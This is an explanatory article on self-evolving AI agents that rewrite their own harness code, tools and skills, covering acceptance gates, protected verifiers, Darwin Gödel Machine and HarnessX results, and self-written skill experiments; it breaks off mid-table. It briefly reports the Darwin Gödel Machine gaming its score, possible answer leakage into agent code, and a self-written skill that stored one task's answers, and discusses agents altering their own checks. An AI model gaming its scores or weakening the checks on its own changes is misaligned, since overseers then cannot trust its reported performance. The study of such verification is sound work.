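# Self-evolving agents that build new parts or modify old ones, and how their self-made changes are verified

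## How an agent changes itself, by building new parts or altering old ones

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that changes its own components based on experience and keeps the changes for later tasks. Research on such agents has grown fast. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 methods for programming agents alone, two from 2023 and 75 from 2026.

These agents run on a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. The software around the model gives it instructions, runs the programs it calls, stores notes between sessions and controls when the agent stops. Engineers call this software the harness, so an agent is a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits the spread of that formula to a series of articles Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026.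 Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer to call the harness a scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts a change to an agent's state as self-evolution only if the change comes from the agent's own runs or feedback on them, it has a lasting effect on behaviour, and the system starts some of the exploration or learning itself. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) holds that an agent revises its harness when it changes the rule for what its memory keeps, but not when it merely appends to a log or shortens its context by a fixed rule. Researchers disagree about whether AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, is self-evolving. Gao and colleagues include it, while Zhou and colleagues leave it out because improving the programs it was set to write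 does not by itself change the agent writing them.

Programs that modify themselves are older than language models. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to remove unproductive ones, as Ren and colleagues recount. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, adopts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Most current systems instead try a change on some examples and keep it if the results look good.

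### One cycle of self-change

*Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a company's agent computes response times for a cloud platform from raw logs. A software update renames a field in the logs and nests some of the data one level deeper, and the next day the agent starts to fail.

The part of the system responsible for self-change first diagnoses the problem by gathering the failed runs and finding that the agent's log parser is still written for the old layout. It then plans an edit, choosing which components to change and whether to add, patch, reorganise or remove them. Next it writes the change: a description of the new layout, a patched parser, and tests that will catch the same failure if it returns. Finally it runs the checks and keeps the change only if they all pass; otherwise the agent continues as it was.

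The version now in use is the incumbent, the proposed version is the candidate, and the rule that decides between them is the acceptance gate. With $H_k$ for the harness after $k$ rounds and $H'$ for the candidate, the whole cycle comes down to

$$H_{k+1} = \begin{cases} H' & \text{if the gate accepts } H' \\ H_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle more finely, into seven operations: select a version to start from, run it on tasks, analyse the runs, mutate the harness, validate the result (optional), gate it, and record the outcome. Selecting and recording matter because many systems keep an archive of past versions and may build on any of them, including ones that scored poorly. An archived version is therefore not necessarily an adopted one, a term Wei and colleagues reserve for a version that the agent will run on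 later tasks.

A person can also decide whether a change is installed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSS, a system that rewrites the source code of agents already in service. MOSS installs a change only after the user approves it, and can roll the change back if the updated agent fails its health checks.

### What can change

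The parts open to change run from the inside of the model to the whole of the software around it:

- weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets
- prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task
- memory, the notes and records that the agent carries from one task to another
- tools, the programs that the model can call, such as a file editor or a web search
- skills, written procedures for a kind of task, sometimes with code attached
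- workflow, the order of the steps and the division of work among several agents
- the whole program, meaning the harness's own source code, which may include the code that carries out the self-change

Weights are the least common target among coding agents. Of the 108 methods Zhou and colleagues count, 51 mainly change memory, skills, tools or context, 43 change the harness, the workflow or the organisation of a team of agents, and 14 change weights. Wei and colleagues give practical reasons for changing the harness instead of the model. Revising the harness needs no retraining and works on a commercial model whose weights the vendor keeps private. It also leaves a readable record, since people can compare two versions of a prompt or program directly, whereas explaining why two sets of weights behave differently may take new experiments.

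Most systems allow changes to only a few of these parts. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes one of the more permissive systems, in which eight kinds of part can change around a fixed model, including the tools, the workflow and the connectors to outside services. The number of decisions a change affects depends little on its size. A one-line edit to the rule for when the agent stops and asks for help can alter more decisions than a new tool of several hundred lines.

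### Building and altering

A synthesis-driven method generates a new component, such as a tool, a skill, a program or a whole agent design. An adaptation-driven method modifies an existing component that works to some degree. Gao and colleagues' survey includes examples of both.

The agent Alita starts with few tools and writes or assembles a new one when its existing set can't handle a task. DRAFT starts with existing tools and rewrites their documentation after trial runs. Ren and colleagues base this approach on the premise that many failed calls come from a mismatch between a tool's description and what the tool can do, while the underlying code is sound.

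APE creates a new prompt by generating a batch of candidates, scoring each on validation examples and keeping the best. ProTeGi takes an existing prompt, writes corrections to it in plain language and applies them as edits. The contrast is sharper for workflows, where FlowReasoner uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a model that builds a new workflow for each query. TextGrad keeps the order of the steps, passes comments on the final output backwards through the workflow and uses them to revise each step.

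The two labels mark the ends of a spectrum and are not the field's standard classification. Surveys usually classify agents by what changes, when it changes (during a task or between tasks) and how (by what kind of feedback). Gao and colleagues add where (in which field of use). Wei and colleagues instead separate text that the agent interprets from code that it executes. The nearest precedent for the distinction used here concerns tools. Ren and colleagues discuss refining tools separately from creating them, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats refinement as a separate axis. The terms can have other meanings elsewhere. In besthub.dev's *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, "synthesis-driven" refers to generating artificial training data.

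Many methods both build new parts and alter old ones. Zhou and colleagues list thirty that change an agent's memory, skills, tools or context, and record whether each one adds, deletes or revises. All thirty add something, and at least seventeen also revise what the agent already has.

A single change can also alter an old part and build a new one at once. Suppose a coding agent edits the file that defines its tools and inserts a function for searching a codebase. The edit is a patch of a few lines to a working program, but it also gives the agent a new tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, can make such edits. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a command line and, during a task, writes its own utilities for editing and searching code and keeps revising them. The log parser repair also did both, patching a tool and adding a new schema and new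 tests.

Wei and colleagues offer a workable way to distinguish altering a part from building a new one, based on the interface. If the rest of the agent still calls the part by the same name, with the same kinds of input and output, the candidate replaces an implementation. If the candidate adds something new to call, it extends the interface. After the search function is added, every old test still applies to the program as a whole, but none of them covers the new function.

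### An invoice reader with 900 known answers

An invented example shows why this matters for checking. A company's agent has a tool that reads invoices and enters the supplier, date, line items and total in a ledger. Bookkeepers have confirmed that the tool read 900 of the 1,000 archived invoices correctly; it failed on the other 100. A new supplier then starts sending invoices in a format the tool cannot read, and staff label five samples by hand.

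The agent can edit the tool. The old and new versions can then run on the same 900 inputs, with the confirmed readings serving as an oracle, a way to check whether an output is correct. Any reading that was right before the edit and wrong after it is a regression.

The agent can instead write a second tool for the new format alone and route that supplier's invoices to it. None of the 900 old invoices is in that format, so only the five samples can test the new tool. They are weak evidence, because a tool that misreads one invoice in five will pass all five about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). By contrast, an edit to the existing tool with a 1% chance of breaking each old invoice would get through all 900 comparisons unnoticed only about once in 8,500 attempts.

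A third option is for the agent to write a new tool from scratch that replaces the old one for every invoice. This is full synthesis, but the 900 invoices can be used to test the new tool just as they would be for an edit, because the job is the same and the right answers are on file.

Verifying a change therefore depends on whether a reference for correct behaviour exists. Adapting an existing component usually provides one, because the component's past work has left a record, but not always. An agent that edits its prompt for payment reminders can compare the new letters with the old ones, but it has no list of correct letters, so the comparison shows only that they differ. Conversely, an agent that writes a new function to add up line items can check any result against arithmetic.

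Even for the edited tool, the archive is a limited test. It cannot show that the tool reads the new format, for which the edited tool also has only five samples, and agreeing with the old tool is no merit on the 100 invoices that the old tool got wrong. The separate tool has an advantage that the sample count doesn't reflect, which is that it leaves the old tool untouched. The old invoices are therefore safe as long as the routing rule keeps sending them to the old tool, and the 900 can be used to test that rule.

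Repairing failures does not protect earlier successes. Suppose an edit fixes 40 of the 100 failures and breaks 50 of the 900 successes. A gate that looked only at the failures would record 40 repairs and accept an agent that reads ten fewer invoices correctly. Cai and colleagues write the overall change as a weighted sum of the two effects. For a tool that always reads the same invoice the same way, the sum is

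$$\text{overall change} = Z \cdot g + (1-Z) \cdot r,$$

where $Z$ is the incumbent's failure rate, $g$ is the change in accuracy on the tasks it failed and $r$ the change on the tasks it got right. Here that gives $0.1 \times 0.40 - 0.9 \times 0.056 \approx -0.01$. With nine successes for every failure, a loss of one point on the successes cancels a gain of nine points on the failures.

Agents that change themselves commonly gain the ability to solve some tasks and lose the ability to solve others. Wang and colleagues ran four methods of self-change on two harnesses and two sets of tasks, and all sixteen resulting agents gained some tasks and lost others. In one case, the average success rate on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, but the average alone would not have shown that the new agent never solved ten tasks that the original had solved at least once in eight tries. Some of these losses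 must be due to chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight tries about 43 percent of the time.

### What each kind of check covers

Checks on a candidate differ first of all in how much of its behaviour they cover.

| Check | What it covers | On the invoice tool | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input that the specification allows | No ledger entry ever has line items that fail to add up to its total | A specification that leaves out something the company needs |
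| Run-time check | One output, as the tool produces it | Block this reading, because its items do not add up | A wrong reading that adds up |
| Test | The inputs that someone chose | Run the 900 old invoices and the five samples | Every other invoice |
| Statistical comparison | An average over tasks like those in the sample | Compare the error rates of both versions on fresh invoices | A small group that gets worse |
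| Human review | What the reviewer reads and understands | A programmer reads the edit before it goes live | Faults that look harmless on the page |

A proof covers the most cases, but it shows only that a component meets its specification, a precise statement of what the component must do or must never do. The Gödel machine had to prove that a change would be useful over the machine's whole future. A more modest proof shows that a component satisfies a contract, which pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that every output must then meet. In the table, the proof and the run-time check enforce the same rule about totals. The proof establishes before installation that no invoice will ever break the rule. The run-time check needs no proof, but it acts only after a bad reading has appeared, so the agent needs another way to handle the invoice.

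Researchers usually check an agent's changes with tests, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. A statistical comparison generalises beyond the chosen cases, but it measures only average performance. Wei and colleagues derive a rule that accepts a candidate only when fresh, independently drawn tasks show, with high probability, that it does better on the mixture of past tasks. They state that a gain on the mixture does not ensure that performance holds for every group of tasks within it. For example, a candidate could pass and still misread every invoice from a supplier who accounts for one percent of the total.

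Human review has no fixed coverage. A bookkeeper may notice that an edit mishandles credit notes, which no test checks for, or overlook a reversed date format. Review also covers less of a larger candidate, since a ten-line patch is easier to read than a new program.

All of these checks stop being reliable if the agent can alter them. The log-parsing framework of Lin and colleagues keeps its tests in an editable registry so that the system can add a regression test with each repair. Wei and colleagues allow a candidate to revise its own provisional checks, but require that it cannot alter the final scoring or the records behind it. The second approach is safer, and some evidence supports it. *Agentic Evolution*, a Microsoft survey of roughly 300 papers, finds that the strongest reported results for autonomous self-change come where deterministic checkers independent of the system are available,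 and that returns diminish where the system relies on its own judgement or on proxies.

The two designs are compatible if the agent may add checks but not weaken the ones its changes must pass. A protected verifier consists of the checking code, test data and statistical records that the agent may not change. In the invoice reader example, the agent could write any number of new tests for the new supplier's format, but it could not edit the 900 confirmed readings or the program that compares them with the tool's output.

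## Systems that rewrite their own code and keep what scores higher

The simplest way to decide whether to keep an agent's changes to its own code is to test the changed agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program can score. Most systems that do this are programming agents, and research on them often uses two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a real Python project and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its patch solves the problem. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages, most of them solved in a single file.

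The best-known results date from 2025 and come from models that newer ones have long since overtaken. SWE-bench Verified is also no longer a useful measure of how well agents program. But the scores still help compare versions of an agent that ran on the same model and tasks.

### A fixed designer and an agent that edits itself

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a separate program called the meta-agent writes the code of a new agent, tests it on a benchmark and uses the result when it writes the next one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the meta-agent itself never changes. ADAS is clearly synthesis-driven, since each candidate is a whole agent design.

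The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own Python codebase, without a separate designer. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which SICA scores its versions on benchmarks and makes the best one the editor. One sub-agent then studies the archive of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate check follows. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that SICA's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

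In ADAS, a better file editor helps only the agent that has it, but in SICA it also helps with the next self-edit, so gains could in principle compound. Gödel Agent, from 2024, had already used one system both to solve tasks and to modify itself. Zhang and colleagues object that solving such a system's tasks may require different skills from rewriting the system. This objection seems not to apply to a programming agent, because rewriting its own code is a programming task, and Zhang and colleagues base their own system on that premise.

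### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its changes instead of proving that they help. Its archive starts with one deliberately simple agent, which has a command line and a file tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. A run then produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children gets the weight

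$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The left-hand factor favours high scorers, while the other favours agents with few children so far. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the parent.

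A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's source code, the log of the failed task, the failed patch, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent is not given the hidden tests, but o1 is, so its proposals could leak answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

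The parent then makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts ten tasks to show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since one run of 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

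Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It stays available even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent and whether the researchers pick it at the end. The agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

Keeping agents that scored lower than their parents proved useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, but later descendants outscored all earlier agents. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, likewise credits some low-scoring ancestors with features that led to breakthroughs. It also mentions cases in which the system gamed its score.

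### From 20% to 50%

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% with o3-mini solving the tasks. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first Polyglot agent and the best one on the whole benchmark, where the score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one and a search adapts to the tasks it sees. The 50.0% on SWE-bench was not checked on additional tasks in this way, and the search used all 200 tasks behind that score.

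The low starting point also accounts for much of the rise. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model, so the search brought a bare agent up to about the level engineers had already reached.

To find out which features of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions that lacked one of them.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
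|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| The top scorer is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress because one bad edit became the basis for all later ones. The version with an unchanging editor did much better, gaining 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require an agent that gets better at editing itself. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are the evidence that self-improvement compounds.

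That evidence is suggestive but limited. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the versions it was compared with have only one reported score each. The full system's run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one with an unchanging editor.

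The last column of the table shows that even in the full system, nearly half of the children had lost the basic ability to edit a codebase. A ten-task trial was enough to remove those, but ranking the ones that still worked was harder.

The best SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over to other models and tasks better than the best Polyglot agent's did. When the researchers switched the SWE-bench agent's model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although the search that produced it had never used Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent. When Claude models replaced o3-mini, its lead on Polyglot shrank to between 1 and 1.5 points, or about three tasks. Zhang and colleagues interpret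 both agents' results as signs of general improvement, but the Polyglot agent's results give little support for that interpretation.

### New parts and edits in the winning agent

The published code shows every change on the path from the starting agent to the best one. On SWE-bench there were six.

| Change | New part or edit |
|---|---|
| Reject a patch that is empty or touches only test files, and try again | A new check, added to the existing workflow |
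| Let the file tool show a chosen range of lines | Edit; old ways of viewing a file still work |
| Let the file tool replace one exact passage of text | Edit; the command for overwriting whole files disappears |
| Summarise older messages when the conversation exceeds the model's limit | New function, where the agent used to give up |
| Write up to three patches, test each and choose the best | Edit to the workflow, mostly joining functions that the agent already had |
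| Show later attempts the earlier patches and their test results | Edit to the workflow |

Four changes led to the best Polyglot agent: a loop of up to three attempts, with feedback from tests the agent runs itself; a file tool with commands to replace, insert and undo; a revised insert command; and a more detailed reading of test results.

None of these ten changes is a separate new tool. This is partly because the diagnosing model was instructed to describe changes to existing tools, and not suggest a new one, if those changes could provide the feature. The mix of changes therefore doesn't show that editing tools works better than building them.

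It is also unclear from the scores which changes improved performance. Each agent on the path inherited all the earlier changes, and the researchers did not report removing them one at a time from the final agent. A change can survive because it helps or because it came with another change that does. Each score also applies to only one implementation of an idea, and the same idea may do well or badly in another. Two agents in the SWE-bench run received the same goal of finer control over file editing. One kept the old editing command and added options to it, while the other, the 24th agent, implemented the feature differently and became the ancestor of a large share of the later improvements.

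One edit on the Polyglot path made a tool worse. It changed the insert command to put new text after the numbered line instead of before it. Line numbers start at 1, so the command can no longer add text at the top of a file that already has content. Other commands still can, and the agent with the faulty command became the top scorer. The overall score on programming tasks did not expose the fault, but directly comparing the old and new commands on a few files would have.

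### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After several searches had finished, they measured how well the score each search had used to choose parents predicted the best score among each agent's descendants.

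An agent's own score poorly predicted how well its best descendant would do. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between the two (where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, the figures were 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's score thus accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's performance. Some of the weakness must be due to noise, since a score based on a few dozen tasks is imprecise. The number of descendants also matters, because the best of thirty agents will tend to beat the best of three, whatever their ancestor was like.

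The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It pools their results:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by the agent and all its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 30 and 33. A has the higher score on its own (50% against 40%), but B has the higher clade score, with 87 out of 180 (48%) against 75 out of 180 (42%). The search will therefore usually build on B.

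The choice of which agent to expand is partly random. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's success rate, then expands the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when a clade has few results, which gives little-tested lines a chance, and it narrows as results accumulate and the budget runs down. The system also separates testing from creation, so it can give one more task to a promising old agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new child on a whole batch of tasks.

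After corrections to keep the target out of the prediction, the clade score correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation is 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Each method's correlation also comes from the tree that method grew, so the comparison is looser than it would be on a common tree.

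Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good a clade will become would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, if proofs use no resources and tests can be repeated at will. The proof does not cover the pooled score, which only estimates how good a clade will become.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clearest advantage as a way to find good agents is speed. All three searches started from the same agent, and each had a budget of 800 test attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, though SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks, but the difference in computing time was much larger. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385.

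A longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the improved agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set, and separately scored the 207 tasks that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of these, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, a gain about two-thirds as large as on the original tasks. SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system on that benchmark, solved 39.6% with the same model, or one task fewer.

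### A gate that forbids regressions

Both Gödel machines archive agents that perform worse than their parents. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a much stricter rule for accepting changes. In each round, a language model summarises the agent's runs, plans changes, writes candidates and reviews them. Ordinary code with no language model then makes the final decision, rejecting any candidate that fails a task the agent had solved before.

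Chen and colleagues tried this on five benchmarks with three models. The best score rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 points. Weaker models tended to gain the most. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, went from 53% to 97% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These results use the highest score reached in up to 15 rounds, on the same tasks that guided the changes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test on unseen tasks. Even an unchanged agent measured 15 times would have a best score several points above its average.

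With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, the score peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and had fallen to 49.5% by the end. The gate was meant to block regressions, but it gave each task two attempts and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time passes such a check 99% of the time. If an edit cuts that success rate to 60%, the agent still passes 84% of the time ($1 - 0.4^2$), so the gate will usually miss the damage, and many such losses can add up.

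Small edits to existing parts can lower an agent's performance as easily as new parts can. On a benchmark of telephone-company customer service, the system responded to failures in five consecutive rounds by adding another reminder to the agent's instructions or to the code that enforces them. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The reviewing model identified the pattern but approved a sixth reminder anyway, and the rate dropped to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a structural change.

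Chen and colleagues' more general remedy was to keep several versions of the harness and send each task to the version that had done best on similar ones. An edit made for one group of tasks then doesn't affect the other groups. On GAIA this raised the final score to 87.4% with no decline, though the score was again measured on the tasks that had guided both the edits and the routing. Dividing the work among the model's four roles appears to have mattered less, since a single agent that did all the work reached 86.4% under the same arrangement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

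The system can also train the model's weights on the runs it collects while changing the harness. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the peak score by 4.3 points on GAIA and 5.0 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with changing the harness alone.

### Ranking edits before running them

Testing uses the most resources in all these searches, and several systems from 2026 are designed to get more out of each test. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs and ranks them by their wins, as chess ratings do, instead of giving each agent an absolute score. It also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives an opinion on each Polyglot task before the full test, and the reviewer evolves with the agent it reviews.

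Darzi and colleagues (October 2026) go further and estimate an edit's value before running it. Their starting agent consists of a prompt and a short program that asks the model for a solution, tests it and allows one more try. The method first generates 96 edits to this agent and its immediate offspring and tests each one four times on 16 tasks. It then uses the results to fit a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's score from the parent's score and eight values computed from the text of the edit. In each of the 24 search rounds that follow, the model proposes eight edits, and the system runs only the one with the highest predicted score.

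Darzi and colleagues divided each benchmark into tasks for fitting the formula, tasks for steering the search, and tasks held out until the final agent was ready. They ran every method twelve times and gave each the same number of test attempts. The table shows the average scores on the held-out tasks. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Agent | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
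|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 81.2% | 57.4% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 initial edits | 85.1% | 82.8% | 60.6% | 24.2% |
| Search that predicts from the parent's score alone | 85.3% | 84.2% | 60.4% | 23.0% |
| Search with Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5% | 85.1% | 64.0% | 25.7% |
| Search that predicts from the parent's score and the edit | 86.6% | 87.0% | 65.2% | 28.4% |

The full prediction has the highest average in every column, but its lead over Huxley-Gödel selection is small. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the lead is 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7), so it could be chance. Its lead in that column over the search that ignores the text of the edit is less likely to be chance, at 2.8 points (interval 0.7 to 5.0). The text of an edit thus seems to hold a little information about its worth. When the researchers checked the formula on initial edits left out of the fitting,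 its ranking agreed only weakly with the measured one (rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34).

The table also gives the most trustworthy estimate of how much such searches improve an agent. On tasks not used in the search, the best method gained between 4 and 8 points over the starting agent, far less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the starting agents, models and tasks differ. Picking the best of the 96 initial edits, all within two steps of the starting agent, gave between a quarter and two-thirds of the best method's gain, and long chains of self-improvement gave the rest.

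The prediction formula is little help in understanding what makes an edit good. Its eight text values come from a random compression of the edit's wording that changes with each run, so they have no fixed meaning a person could interpret. A high prediction also doesn't indicate whether the edit adds a part or alters one.

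## Experiments on tools and skills that agents write for themselves

The searches described so far score whole agents, so they give little information about whether any one new part works. Several studies from 2026 test skills and tools more directly. They give the same model the same tasks and vary only whether a component was written by a person, written by a model, or left out.

### Skills from people and skills from the agent

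*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from professional work, such as analysing hedge funds' regulatory filings, and paired each with one or more skills that had passed human review. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with these curated skills and three times without them, and a program checked each result.

The curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. However, the skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked.

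For three of the combinations, the agent also wrote skills for itself. In one session it read the task, looked through the files and wrote one or more skills, following Anthropic's published guide to skill writing. It was told not to solve the task in that session. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills to help.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
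|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored between 8.1 and 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with no skills. Missing data can explain only a little of this drop. Between three and eight of the 261 attempts per combination are missing, and counting them all as failures would lower the scores by about one point for Claude and GPT and three for Gemini. The Claude runs with self-written skills also used a higher reasoning setting than the runs without skills, which should have helped them.

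The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a much smaller deficit. Across five combinations with older models, self-written skills lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 1.4. The agent wrote down what it knew and solved the task in the same session, so it was very unlikely to overlook its own notes. The later version also used different models, so its new two-session procedure may explain only part of the difference.

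The curated skills had a large advantage because of what their writers knew. No agent completed the task on hedge funds' filings without skills, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with a skill that documented the regulator's database, the layout of the filings and how to compare one quarter with the next. Li and colleagues also rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and chose skills well above the usual quality of public ones.

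The skills were not allowed to contain a task's file names or answers, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that many still amount to a step-by-step solution. For a task on flooding, one skill explains how to download water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days above them. An agent that doesn't know the address can't write the second skill, however good it is at writing skills. The gap between the last two columns of the table therefore partly measures what the skill writers knew.

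### Unread skills, lost time and confident errors

To find out why the self-written skills did so badly, Li and colleagues read a few runs, chosen because the gaps between conditions were extreme. They found three problems.

Agents often ignored the skills. In ten of the twelve runs examined on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned them while solving the task.

Writing the skill also took time from the task because, on Claude Code, both sessions ran within one trial. In a task that required converting a 3D scene to another file format, the writing session produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The log ends with no skill written and no answer in the required location.

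When an agent did use its own skill, it could accept a wrong assumption without checking it. For a task on computing the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote a skill with a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that converted them. In both solving sessions, the agent ran the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the task's test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the case is weaker evidence that the assumption was unreasonable than that assumptions pass from the agent writing a skill to the agent using it.

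These problems don't fully explain the measured deficits. A skill that an agent never opens cannot lower its score by much, yet the deficits were largest on Codex and Gemini CLI, where most of the audited runs ignored the skills. The lost time occurred on Claude Code, which had the smallest deficit. Either the runs that did open their skills went very badly, or something else differed between the two sets of runs, and a dozen hand-picked cases are not enough to tell which.

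The clearest success among the self-written skills came from one that contained the answers to a single task. On that task, which involved an unstable web page, Claude Code succeeded every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. It had written the skill in the same environment as the test, and the skill listed that page's faulty components and every element the checking program would inspect. Keeping the skill would not have helped a self-evolving agent with other pages.

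### Guidance that the model did not need

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) tested skills that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, one for each of four kinds of data work. Nobody edited the skills or chose among drafts. Huang pasted the skill's text in front of each task to make sure the models read it. Nine model configurations each attempted 56 tasks three times, and the majority result counted. As a control, Huang replaced the skill with instructions about office supplies that had the same length and format.

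| Kind of task (14 of each) | No skill | Generated skill | Office-supply text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data with database queries | 88.9% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Reporting in a fixed format | 97.6% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Cleaning data | 57.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
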